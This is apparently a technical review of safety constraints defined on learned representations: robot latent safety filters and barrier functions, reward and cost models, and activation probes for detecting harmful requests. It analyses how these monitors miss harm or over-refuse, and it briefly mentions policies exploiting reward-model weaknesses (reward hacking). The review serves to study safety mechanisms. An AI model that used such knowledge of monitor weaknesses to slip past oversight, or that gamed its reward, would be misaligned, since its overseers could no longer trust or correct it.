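# Do safety constraints written in learned representations track real-world harm?

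## What it means to define harm inside a learned representation

A latent constraint is a safety rule that an AI system applies to its learned representation of a situation, not to the situation itself. An engineer can write a rule against collisions as an equation that keeps the distance between a robot arm and an obstacle above some number. But suppose the arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Nobody can write an equation for a spill, because it would need the position of every sweet and the shape of the soft, crumpling bag, and the robot's cameras don't show the inside of the bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, instead labelled camera images by hand and trained a classifier on the robot's internal encoding of those images. The robot avoids whatever the classifier marks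 as a spill, so whether it prevents real spills depends on how accurately the classifier identifies them.

An encoder is a learned function that turns an observation, such as an image or a text, into a vector of numbers called the latent. In the simulations of Nakamura and colleagues, the latent has 544 numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. In a language model, the activations at a layer (the numbers the network computes on the way to its next word) serve as the latent. The failure set, written F, contains all the states of the world that count as harm, whether or not any model can recognize them. For the robot, F contains every arrangement of arm, bag and table in which sweets have fallen out.

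A latent constraint marks a region of the latent space as unsafe. In robotics, this is usually done with a margin function ℓ, which gives each latent z a learned score, and the unsafe region is the set of latents with ℓ(z) < 0. This region is a set of vectors, and only the labelled examples connect it to F, which is a set of physical situations. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfectly solved filter would only assure that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

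Three families of safety mechanism rest on this construction.

Latent safety filters come from robotics. A safety filter checks each action a robot proposes and substitutes a safer one when it predicts failure. A latent safety filter predicts failure with a world model, which consists of an encoder and a learned predictor of how the latent representation changes after an action.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes them as models that learn from preference data to score the quality of a text with a single number. Preference data are judgments by people or other AI systems about which answer is better. Developers use the score to train a language model or to choose among its answers. The score has no built-in boundary between harmful and harmless text, so the unsafe region is wherever the score is low enough for training or selection to avoid it.

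Activation probes are small classifiers that use a language model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. They need little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google runs on its Gemini models.

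### From harm to threshold

Several steps connect harm in the world to the decision to block. Something harmful happens, or doesn't. A person or a program labels the case. A sensor or a text captures part of the case, and the encoder keeps part of that. A learned function scores the resulting latent, and a threshold turns the score into "accept" or "refuse". An error can enter at any step, and later steps can rarely undo it.

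Harm labels can be wrong for mundane reasons. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze that contained a block, and counted touching the block or a wall as harm. They trained all their encoders and classifiers on labels that left out contacts made while the ball was being pushed. They evaluated on corrected labels, but a classifier that fitted the original labels perfectly would have classified some collisions as safe.

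More often the label is a deliberate proxy. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate without letting the wax go above 72°C. Their program marked a moment as unsafe when the average brightness of the wax in an infrared image passed 0.75, which corresponds to that temperature on average. In a second task, pouring rice, they counted a failure only when more than five spilled grains were visible.

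For language models, the proxy tends to be a policy document. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at Reflection AI on labels from another language model. That model produced the labels by working through a fixed graph of questions about the company's cyber policy. If the outcomes still possible at the end did not all agree, the stretch of conversation got no label and was not used for supervision. The probe therefore learns to detect harm as the policy defines it and as a language model applies the policy, in cases clear enough for a verdict.

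A learned representation is also limited by what its observations can reveal. An ordinary colour camera does not measure the temperature of wax. With that camera alone, Kim and colleagues' filter failed to lift the pan in time in 85% of trials. With an infrared camera added, it lifted the pan in time in every trial. Text has the same limitation. In a 2026 post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic notes that a legitimate attempt to break into a computer system differs from a criminal one in who does the work and under what authorization. A request to write the exploit may read the same in both cases.

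The encoder can also discard information that the observation contains. In the maze of Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, the camera images plainly show the block in the ball's path. The world model's encoder, trained to predict the next latent, keeps the ball's position and speed but drops the block.

An error in the score is different. The latent may well carry the relevant information, but the classifier responds to something that only correlates with harm. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied linear probes, the simplest kind of classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The training prompts, from the XSTest test set, include harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. On a different collection, OR-Bench, the probes for four models still flagged between 29%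 and 42% of the prompts that sound dangerous but are benign. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. So the probes had learned to respond to alarming language as well as to actual danger. These numbers alone don't show how much of the error comes from the probe and how much from the activations it reads, and the remedy depends on the source.

The threshold is set last, and it can fail even when everything before it stays the same. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the same probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts receive lower scores overall. Developers also deliberately set thresholds that err in the direction they prefer. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity classifiers, a band of mostly benign requests that it would rather allow but blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through.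 It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

### What counts as a match

Comparing a region of latent space with a set of physical states requires expressing both in the same space. A state of the world x produces an observation g(x), which the encoder E maps to the latent Φ(x) = E(g(x)). If the constraint refuses a region U of the latent space, pulling U back to the world gives the set R of refused states, which contains every x for which Φ(x) lies in U. The constraint matches the harm if and only if R = F, where F is the set of harmful states.

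A state in F but outside R is a miss, a harmful case that the constraint accepts, and a state in R but outside F is a needless refusal. Safe control theory often requires only that there be no misses. For example, *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires that the states behind the latent safe set all lie inside the true safe set. This requirement is sensible for a certificate, but a filter that refuses everything also meets it, so F and R match only if there are no needless refusals either.

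With some encoders, no region of latent space can match the set of harmful world states. The fiber of a latent is the set of all world states that the encoder maps to it, and a constraint on latents must treat every state in a fiber the same way. If the fiber contains a harmful state and a harmless one, the constraint gets one of them wrong. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian built 600 pairs of scenes to show this. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball and the same action, but the block's position differed so that the action caused a collision in only one. The filter on the world model's latent did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair. It refused both actions in 484 pairs, which makes 484 needless refusals, and accepted both in the other 116, which makes 116 misses.

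*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs an extreme case, a system with two coordinates in which the encoder keeps only one and safety falls without limit as the other grows. Every latent's fiber, the set of states encoded to it, then contains an unsafe state, so no latent can be accepted as safe. A filter can classify the system as safe while its physical state gets steadily worse. The latent model can still predict each next latent exactly, so its prediction error does not reveal the danger.

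Sets show where a constraint errs, but not how often. Measuring that requires rates over some collection of cases. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the constraint accepts, and the refusal rate is the share of harmless cases that it refuses. Nakamura and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. They compared the filter's verdicts with the true set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. The filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Since only 22% of the states were truly unsafe, the miss rate was about 1.4% and the refusal rate about 2.7%. The filter's verdicts closely matched the true set, but the bag of sweets example has no known true set for comparison.

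### AUC and the missing threshold

Papers on probes and other detectors mostly report a different number, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged. It involves no threshold, but a deployed filter needs one to decide whether to accept or refuse. Suppose that on one dataset harmful cases score between 3 and 4 and harmless cases between 1 and 2, and that on a second dataset every score is two points lower. The AUC is 1 on both, but a threshold of 2.5 catches every harmful case in the first dataset and none in the second. The probes that Tsatsos tested show a milder version of this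 on real prompts, along with some real loss of ranking. Their AUC fell from 0.88–0.93 on XSTest to 0.67–0.84 on OR-Bench, while the share of harmful prompts they caught fell much more, from 90% to 34% or less.

Designers set the threshold according to which error they most want to avoid. Alfano and colleagues limit false alarms. With a threshold that flags at most 5% of benign validation conversations, their probe catches 93.1% of harmful stretches of text. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian limit misses through conformal calibration, which uses held-out harmful cases to set the threshold so that the chance of a miss stays below a chosen level. Lowering that level means refusing more safe actions. On the world model's latent, a permitted miss rate of 20% leads to refusing 4% of safe actions, a rate of 2% to refusing 30%, and a rate of 0.2% to refusing 67%. Kramár and colleagues set no limit on either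 error. Because they want a probe that almost never fires on ordinary users, they minimize a weighted sum in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

### Rare harm and the meaning of a flag

That weighting is due to the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. Suppose 1% of cases are harmful, and a constraint misses 2% of these and refuses 5% of the harmless ones. Those rates are good by the standards of the field. In 10,000 cases, they give the following counts.

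| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 98 | 495 | 593 |
| Accepted | 2 | 9,405 | 9,407 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 593 flags, 98 are real hazards, about one in six. This share, the precision, is πT / (πT + (1 − π)F₀), where π is the base rate, T is the share of harmful cases caught, and F₀ is the refusal rate on harmless cases. On a test set that is half harmful, 95% of the same constraint's flags would be right, but its AUC would be identical in both settings.

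Test sets usually resemble the second setting. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of attack in records of an AI agent's actions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. These detectors read logs of tool calls rather than activations, but the same arithmetic applies to both. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, yet at an attack rate of 2% it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless cases that resemble attacks moved the precision from 3.9% to 11.7%. A refusal rate likewise depends on the mixture of cases used to measure it.

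Even very good detectors have this problem. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical deployment in which a defence stops 90% of attacks and disturbs one benign interaction in a thousand. If one interaction in a thousand is an attack, slightly under half of the defence's interventions stop an attack.

A constraint with low precision can still be useful. In the table above, the accepted pile contains 2 harmful cases in 9,407, so the constraint has cut the rate of harm among accepted cases nearly fiftyfold. Five in six flags are false alarms, and how much they matter depends on what a flag triggers. A robot that brakes for a moment loses little, and phoning to confirm a large bank transfer may be worthwhile even if many of the calls are false alarms. Blocking a security engineer in the middle of a repair is harder to justify at that rate.

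## How a robot's latent safety filter works

Nakamura and colleagues started building the filter for the bag of sweets with 1,300 recordings of a robot arm handling an open bag. Two cameras, one on the arm's wrist and one facing the scene, took 15 pictures a second. The arm moved at random in 1,000 recordings, picked up the bag without spilling in 150, and picked it up and spilled sweets in the other 150. The recordings had to include spills because the filter can only guard against outcomes that its world model can predict.

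The first step is to train the world model. The team used DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a large collection of images, as the encoder and left it unchanged. It divides each camera image into 256 patches and turns each patch into 384 numbers. The team then trained a second network to predict the next latent from the last three latents and the arm's movements. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted latent and the one encoded from the next camera images. This stage uses no information about spills. In simulations, the team instead used a world model that learns its own encoder, and trained the failure classifier alongside it. Mootz and colleagues describe another design, in which a separate encoder learns only from the safety labels and the world model stays unchanged.

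The lead author then labelled the recordings by picking the frame in each at which the failure began. Every frame from there on counted as a failure and every earlier frame as safe. Labelling all 1,300 recordings took about two and a half hours, or seven seconds each. The work was quick because the labeller didn't have to judge whether the frames before the failure were dangerous. For example, a frame in which the bag has tipped too far to save still counts as safe if no sweet has fallen out yet.

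The margin function ℓ, negative for failures, is a small network. Its training minimizes a two-sided hinge loss:

L = mean over safe frames of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + mean over failed frames of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

If δ = 0.5, a safe frame that scores 0.7 adds nothing to the loss, one that scores 0.2 adds 0.3, and one that scores −0.1 adds 0.6. For failed frames the signs are reversed. If δ were zero, the network could score every frame zero and have no loss, so a positive δ is needed to make it separate safe frames from failed ones. The loss averages the two groups separately so that the many safe frames don't outweigh the rare failures. Once a frame is on the correct side of zero by at least δ, its exact score doesn't affect the loss. Training therefore determines the sign of ℓ but does almost nothing to make its value reflect how close a safe frame is to a spill.

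### Already failed and doomed to fail

The margin function turns negative only once sweets are on the table, but a filter has to act earlier, while the arm can still prevent a spill. If someone yanks the closed end of the bag upwards, there is a moment when every sweet is still inside but no movement of the arm can keep them there.

For this purpose, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, adds an unsafe set to the failure set. The unsafe set contains the states from which the robot will end up in the failure set whatever it does. The method computes the unsafe set from the failure set by means of a value function V. In the latent space, V satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

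V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent that the world model predicts after action a. If the model predicts several possible latents, V(z′) is averaged over them. V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will reach from now on if it acts as well as it can. The equation takes a minimum because a single spill counts as a failure, however well the rest of the task goes. An ordinary reward would add up over time, so good moments could offset a spill.

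Suppose the bag is in the gripper, nothing has fallen out, and the margin is 0.6. The arm has three possible movements, which lead to latents with values of −0.7, −0.5 and −0.2. The best of these is −0.2, so V = min(0.6, −0.2) = −0.2. The negative value means failure is unavoidable, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose the previous state had a margin of 0.8, with one movement leading to this state and another leading to a state with value 0.5. Its value is min(0.8, 0.5) = 0.5, so it is safe as long as the filter blocks the first movement.

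The minimum also means that V can never exceed ℓ, so the unsafe set includes every latent that the classifier marks as failed. Classifier errors also affect how earlier states are judged. If ℓ is wrongly positive for some kind of spill, the states that lead up to that spill can look safe, while harmless states become forbidden if they lead only to states where ℓ is wrongly negative.

The two sets differed clearly in simulated tests with a robot arm and two standing blocks. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a sequence of movements that knocks the blocks over. The margin function marked a failure only in the last frame, step 28, when the blocks had fully fallen. V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip.

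### Solving the equation and using the answer

A computer can solve the Bellman equation on a grid only when there are a few state variables. The latent contains hundreds of numbers, so the team approximated V by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves its estimates by trial and error. The trials take place inside the world model, which the robotics literature calls the robot's imagination, so the network can learn from thousands of simulated spills without the robot spilling another real bag. Each trial starts from the latent of a recorded image, because an arbitrary vector might not correspond to any scene. In the car simulation described below, a trial stops after 25 predicted steps, before the predictions drift too far from anything in the data.

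One change to the equation makes the learning stable:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

The discount factor γ is just below 1, which makes repeated updates converge to a single solution. At the team's setting of 0.9999, the value in the example above changes from −0.2 to −0.19992. For the arm, a second network, called the safety policy, learns which movement keeps V as high as possible.

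When the robot is running, a task policy or a human operator proposes a movement. The world model predicts the next latent, and if that latent's value is above a threshold ε, the movement goes ahead. Otherwise the safety policy takes over for that step. In theory ε should be zero, but the team set it to 0.4 in the block simulation and 0.3 on the real robot to allow for learning errors and system delays. Margins run from −1 to 1.

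### The test against a known answer

In the simulated car test, the one with a known true set, the car moves at 1 metre per second and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. It must stay out of a circle with a radius of half a metre. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car heading for the centre of the circle has to start turning about half a metre before the edge. If it starts any later, it can't avoid entering the circle, even though it is still outside when it begins to turn.

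The team trained the world model on 2,000 random drives and gave the filter only camera images and the car's heading. For comparison, they trained a second filter with the same reinforcement learning method but gave it the car's true position and dynamics and the exact formula for the obstacle. The image-based filter reached an F1 score of 0.984, and the comparison filter reached 0.987. F1 combines the share of "safe" verdicts that are correct with the share of safe states that the filter labels "safe".

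The filter that used the true state accepted 5% of unsafe states, more than three times the image-based filter's rate, and refused 1% of safe states, less than half the image-based rate. Extra information can't make the problem harder, so the filter's additional misses must come from the approximate solution for V. That error would remain even with a perfect representation.

A safety filter can recognize danger in time and still fail to prevent a crash, because its safety policy also has to steer away from the danger. The team started the car from 250 states in which the exact solution guarantees an escape. The image-based policy kept the car safe in 240 cases, and the policy with the true state did so in 246.

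These are good results under favorable conditions. The simulator supplied every label, the image and heading showed everything that mattered, and random driving covered all the car's possible moves. The team then removed the last of these advantages by training a world model on drives with no right turns. The resulting filter marked states as unsafe whenever the only escape was to the right, which led to needless refusals. Missing examples of failure, such as a kind of crash that never appears in the recordings, would instead cause the filter to miss unsafe states.

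### Toppling blocks and spilled sweets

In the block simulation, the arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither falls. This constraint goes beyond collision avoidance, because a rule that forbids contact would make the task impossible. The task policy was trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over, but it still knocked them over in 36% of 50 runs. With the latent safety filter, that fell to 20%, and the arm lifted the green block safely in the remaining 80%.

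The team also tried SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the risk of a future failure. With a risk limit of 0.1, blocks fell in 28% of runs. Halving the limit reduced this to 22%, but the arm then left the task unfinished in 70% of runs. Both methods used the same world model and failure classifier, so the difference comes from the Bellman equation and the policy trained on it. Blocks still fell in ten of the 50 filtered runs (20%), even though the labels in the simulation were exact.

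For the real bag of sweets, the team deliberately trained a bad task policy. Human operators showed the arm how to lift the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing fell out. On an open bag, the policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs and often lost about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15. Three of those four runs lost a single sweet, and the fourth lost 24% of the bag. Fifteen runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but the drop in severity is striking because the classifier treats one spilled sweet and half a bag as the same failure, so nothing in the training favored smaller spills.

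A second policy, trained on good demonstrations, lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. When a person controlled the arm, the filter stopped a sharp upward pull on the closed end, slowed a side-to-side swing, and allowed a grasp at the open end.

The team trained the filter on red Skittles bags on a wooden table, and it also prevented spills with green bags, purple bags and a black tablecloth. It failed with M&M's bags, which are stiffer and more papery. For the classic variety, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. The team suspects that the encoder gives similar latents to all the bags, which helps when only the colour changes. But the part of the world model that predicts movement had learned only how Skittles bags behave, so the robot may have represented the M&M's bag as a Skittles bag and predicted its movement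 incorrectly.

That failure illustrates a limit that Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. Any assurance from their method is relative to the robot's representation of the world, and so to the data behind the world model and the classifier. The world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong, and the team has no bound on how their errors combine. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that errors in the world model can pass into the value function. The method also assumes that the latent contains the features on which the harm depends, an assumption that Kim and colleagues test.

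Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) built filters on several vision networks in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*. Their results suggest that the choice of encoder matters a great deal. In their car task, they trained V on the simulator's exact distance to the nearest obstacle, so classifier error could not affect the results. Without a filter, the car spent an average of 8.2 time steps per run in a failure state. Four of the six filters with frozen encoders did slightly worse, at 8.4 to 9.8 steps. When the team let the encoder change during safety training, the best filter reached 0.6 steps.

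A good failure classifier doesn't guarantee a good filter. In the experiments, one version of DINOv2 gave some of the best classifiers on three tasks but never gave the filter with the fewest violations. A classifier only has to recognize harm that has already happened, while the value function needs features that indicate what will happen next. An encoder may preserve the first kind of information better than the second. High accuracy on labelled failures is therefore weak evidence that a filter will prevent them.

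*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Li, 2026) applies the same method to a walking humanoid robot that has to avoid bins on the floor. The filter changes the robot's speed and direction, while an existing controller moves the joints. In simulation, the robot had fewer collisions with a camera and laser scanner together than with either sensor alone. Li had to adjust the filters with recordings from the physical robot before using them on it.

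### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Under the filter's crude switching rule, the robot abandons the proposed movement when V drops too low and instead takes the action that keeps V highest. With a bag of sweets, this usually means leaving the bag where it is.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, look for the smallest correction that keeps the robot safe. A control barrier function B is positive on a set of safe states, and from each of them the robot has an action that satisfies

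B(next state) ≥ α B(current state)

for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, a state with B = 0.5 may lead only to states with B of at least 0.45, and a state with B = 0.1 only to states with at least 0.09. The robot may approach the boundary, but ever more slowly. Among the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action.

In theory the value function V already qualifies as a barrier function, but the learned version works badly. The hinge loss produces a margin function that jumps from clearly positive to clearly negative at the edge of the failure set and is nearly flat elsewhere. V has the same shape, so almost every action gets the same high score until just before failure, and the filter has no basis for choosing one correction over another.

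The team proves a bound on how steep V can be. Let L_ℓ be the steepest slope of the margin function and L_f the most by which one time step can stretch the distance between two states. If γL_f < 1, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f) }

So a smooth margin function guarantees a smooth V. The evidence that a steep margin function makes V steep is experimental and doesn't come from the bound. The condition on L_f is also strict. With the discount factor of 0.995 that the team used in training, L_f must stay below about 1.005, so nearby states can hardly move apart. The team acknowledges that latent spaces may not satisfy its assumptions and that contact between objects can weaken the bound.

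Their remedy is to add a gradient penalty during training. They pick a random point on the line between a safe latent and a failed one, and penalize the margin function if its slope there differs from a small target. The penalty needs no new labels. In a car simulation with two obstacles, the largest jump in the margin between steps fell from 1.2 to 0.17, and the F1 score rose from 0.981 to 0.991.

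The labels still determine only the sign of the smoother score. Its size now depends on straight-line distances between latents, which need not reflect how close the bag is to spilling. This is a bigger problem for a barrier filter, which relies on the size of V everywhere, than for a switching filter, which mostly needs V to cross the threshold at the right place.

The second change is to the training data for V. In the original method, the value network learns mostly from the actions of the cautious safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. A barrier filter has to score the task policy's actions, so the team took half of the imagined trials from each policy. In a test with a fixed unsafe lift, a robot using the filter trained without this mixture moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials.

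In the car simulation, the unfiltered policy avoided collisions in 41% of runs. With the smooth margin, the switching filter and the barrier filter both avoided collisions in all 100 runs, and the barrier filter's corrections were on average 45% smaller than the switching filter's. Without the gradient penalty, the barrier filter's corrections were only 13% smaller than those of the corresponding switching filter.

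On the real robot, the team ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter, no gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter replaced every spill with a stall, so it made the robot safer but no more useful. In many of the same situations, the full barrier filter guided the arm to a safe grasp. It stalled only from one starting position, where it sometimes pushed the arm into situations the task policy hadn't learned to handle. Zero spills in 60 trials is a strong result, but it is also consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

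### Choosing the hazard at run time

All the filters described so far use a fixed definition of harm, so a new constraint requires training a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define the harm by showing the robot a picture of it. The robot in the paper sweeps small objects across a table with a brush. One user may want a certain corner kept clear, while another may want everything swept into it.

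The encoder turns the picture into a latent, and another network, the projector, maps this latent and the current scene's latent into a smaller space. The filter then computes the cosine similarity of the two projected vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The margin is minus this similarity, and the scene counts as failed when the margin is at or below a threshold δ, so raising δ makes the forbidden region larger. The team set δ using conformal calibration on pairs of images labelled as showing the same failure. They trained the value function with random images from the recordings as the picture to avoid, so that a single network covers many possible hazards.

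Researchers tested AnySafe on a simulated car with 50 different pictures, each placing the obstacle in a different spot. It reached an F1 score of 0.971, compared with 0.980 for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle, and kept the car safe from 92.4% of the starting states, compared with 90.8%. The drawback of AnySafe's flexibility is that it accepted more of the unsafe states, 8.2% compared with 4.1% for the fixed filter, although the fixed filter faced only the obstacle it was trained for.

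Without the projector, the filter accepted 48% of the unsafe states. Two latents from the world model can be similar for many reasons besides the car's position. The projector learns to isolate position because the team trained it on similarity scores computed from the car's true coordinates or, for the sweeping robot, from the positions of the objects in the image. The user specifies a hazard with a picture, but these scores determine which features of the picture count. Someone who wanted to forbid a wet table or a cracked plate would need a projector trained on similarity in wetness or damage.

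The threshold δ controls the size of the forbidden region. With δ calibrated for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. On the real table, the team compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for one region. When the picture showed objects between two of these regions, AnySafe detected the danger and none of the fixed filters did. AnySafe claims this flexibility only for images in the world model's training data.

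Naming a hazard in a sentence would be even more convenient. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one filter to follow instructions such as "avoid the milk box". Using camera images, the filter cut the share of runs with collisions from 76% to 46% in a block-moving task and from 84% to 72% in a wiping task. The share of blocks delivered also fell, from 100% to 40%, as did the share of dirt wiped away, from 62% to 6%. The filter responded to the words in a separate test of the block task, where the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and an unnamed one in 74%. When the named object was absent from the filter's training, the arm touched it in 52% of runs.

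Better vision alone would not fix this. When the team gave the filter the exact positions of all objects, collisions in the block task stayed at 46%. The team also hoped to replace the separate margin function with a model trained on images and text that could detect failures from a written constraint. The most accurate of the eleven models they tried detected 56% of the failures, so they trained the filter on distances from the simulator instead.

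## How reward models and probes mark unsafe text

A latent constraint on text is simpler than a robot's safety filter, because a developer only has to add a function that scores the language model's activations. In reward models and the simplest probes, that function is a weighted sum of the activations, with learned weights. Whether a score means "harmful" depends on how the developer trains the function.

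### Scores learned from comparisons

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), with one that outputs a single number. The new layer computes the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as r(x, y) = w · h, where h is the activations it receives at the last token of the text and w is the list of learned weights. Training normally adjusts the rest of the network too, so it can develop new features that help predict people's judgments.

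Each training example consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or an AI system preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the two scores into the probability that the first answer wins:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) converts any number into a probability. For each pair, training minimizes

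L = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

If a refusal scores 2 and a set of dangerous instructions scores 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the judges prefer the refusal. The loss is 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they prefer the instructions. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers being compared, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same loss as any other pair one point apart. Because both answers respond to the same prompt, training never has to put answers to different prompts on a common scale. When both answers are harmful, the model only learns to rank the less harmful one higher. The loss doesn't mark both as unacceptable, so the model has no built-in boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

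Developers use these scores to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, in which the language model maximizes its reward minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting version. Very different answers can receive the same score, and training can exploit this weakness.

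### A cost with a meaningful zero

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, scored harm separately from helpfulness. Their annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Separating the two judgments also improved agreement among annotators, which was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

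The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness data train a cost model C. A higher cost means more harm, so the sign is the reverse of the robot's margin function. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful answer, the loss is

L = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two give zero a meaning. Dai and colleagues interpret them as comparisons with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and costs zero. A harmful answer should come out as more harmful than this one, and a harmless answer as less harmful.

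Suppose a cost model assigns 1.5 to a harmful answer and −0.5 to a harmless one. The three terms of its loss are 0.13, 0.20 and 0.47, for a total of 0.80. Adding 1 to both values leaves the first term unchanged but raises the total to 1.18, because the harmless answer's value is now positive when it should be negative. An ordinary reward model's loss would not change.

In the first of three training rounds, the sign of the cost model's output matched the annotators' safety label for 95.6% of test answers. In the later rounds, after researchers had added prompts that exposed weaknesses in the language model, it matched for about 85%. The cost model identified the more harmful of two answers less accurately, about 75% of the time in every round.

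Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so the team limited the average cost instead. During training, a weight on the cost rises while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below. Unlike the robot filter's minimum over time, an average lets good answers make up for bad ones. With a limit of zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 each can offset a harmful answer with a cost of 5. Even so, on the team's own test prompts, the share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53% for the original model to 2.5% after three rounds of training.

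The comparisons helped even though the safety labels define the boundary. Training reduced harm much less when the team used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost. But the comparisons can also distort the boundary. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that when both answers are harmless, the first term still pushes up the cost of the less safe one. It gives two examples of safe answers that the earlier cost model scored as unsafe. Such errors aren't inevitable, since costs of −3 and −1 for two harmless answers would satisfy all three terms. Two examples also can't show how common the errors are. The paper's own cost model is a classifier trained directly on labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps a separate cost model with zero as the threshold for harm.

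### Benchmark accuracy and usefulness in training

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. Most of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and a model succeeds if it scores the right answer highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In the safety part, the right answer declines the request and the other three comply. The leading models in mid-2025 got between 88% and 97% of these prompts right. Like the training loss, this test only compares answers to the same prompt, so it can't measure whether a single score threshold would separate harmful from harmless text.

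A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its performance better in some uses than in others. In an experiment by the benchmark's team, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. For each question, each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. Reward models with higher benchmark scores generally picked better answers (correlation 0.87). None of the seven tests measured harm, so this result doesn't show that a reward model with a high safety score picks safer answers.

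The link was much weaker in training. The team used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 points across nine tests. Most reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 raised that average to around 60, so a higher benchmark score made little difference within that range.

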